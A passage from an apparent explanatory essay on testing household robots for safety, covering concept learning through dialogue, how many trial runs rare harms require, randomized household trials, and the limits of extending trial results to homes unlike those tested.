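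Rubavicius and colleagues (2024) have since studied robots that meet an unfamiliar concept in the middle of a task. A user might ask for two Granny Smith apples when the robot has never learned what those are. Their system, SECURE, asks questions, learns from corrections and works out what each remark implies about the other objects in view. In a simulated world of blocks and with real apples, it needed less data than agents that didn't converse or didn't draw these inferences. An unknown kind of apple is an easier problem than an unknown kind of stroke, though, because the robot can tell from the user's request that it has something to learn.

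None of these methods reliably detects harm that appears after the planning horizon, so somebody has to keep checking on the people in the home. If a robot fetches everything for a woman, a strength test every few months would reveal that she was getting weaker. The designers could then include her strength in the model and lower the value of plans that reduce it.

### When a limited model is good enough

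A robot needs more evidence when its worst possible mistake is more harmful. In the kitchen, mopping is worth 10 and a fall −500, so mopping does more good than harm if it causes a fall less than 2% of the time. If a robot mops 150 times under normal conditions and nobody falls, its designers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%. If the worst outcome were a death valued at −100,000, the rate would have to be below 1 in 10,000, and the designers would need about 30,000 runs without a death for the same confidence.

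Such a trial tests the robot's probabilities, but it tests for missing variables only if the researchers also record outcomes that aren't in the model. They could give robots to some households at random and compare all injuries, hospital visits and complaints between households with and without robots. Unforeseen harm from the robots could show up as a difference between the two groups even if nobody knew the cause. To catch harm beyond the robot's planning horizon, the trial has to run for longer than the robot plans ahead.

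Designers can't ethically test every action this way. Among 20 people having strokes, there is a 94% chance that at least one has a bleed, so a trial of the Utilibot's aspirin rule would probably expose its mistake quickly, but by harming a patient. Designers should start with hospital records and expert review, and if those don't settle the question, the robot should leave the drug to paramedics.

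A good result also applies only to homes like those in the trial. A robot tested with healthy adults may have no variable for a crawling baby who licks the floor. Before the robot starts work in a new home, someone should compare the household with those in the trial. The robot should also return to its cautious default when it detects a person or product that the trial didn't include.

No trial can measure effects over centuries. The symmetry argument is a good reason to ignore them for one robot mopping one kitchen, but a weaker one for a company that installs the same software in millions of homes. At that scale, a small change in how often people exercise or see their relatives would shift the habits of a whole population in the same direction.
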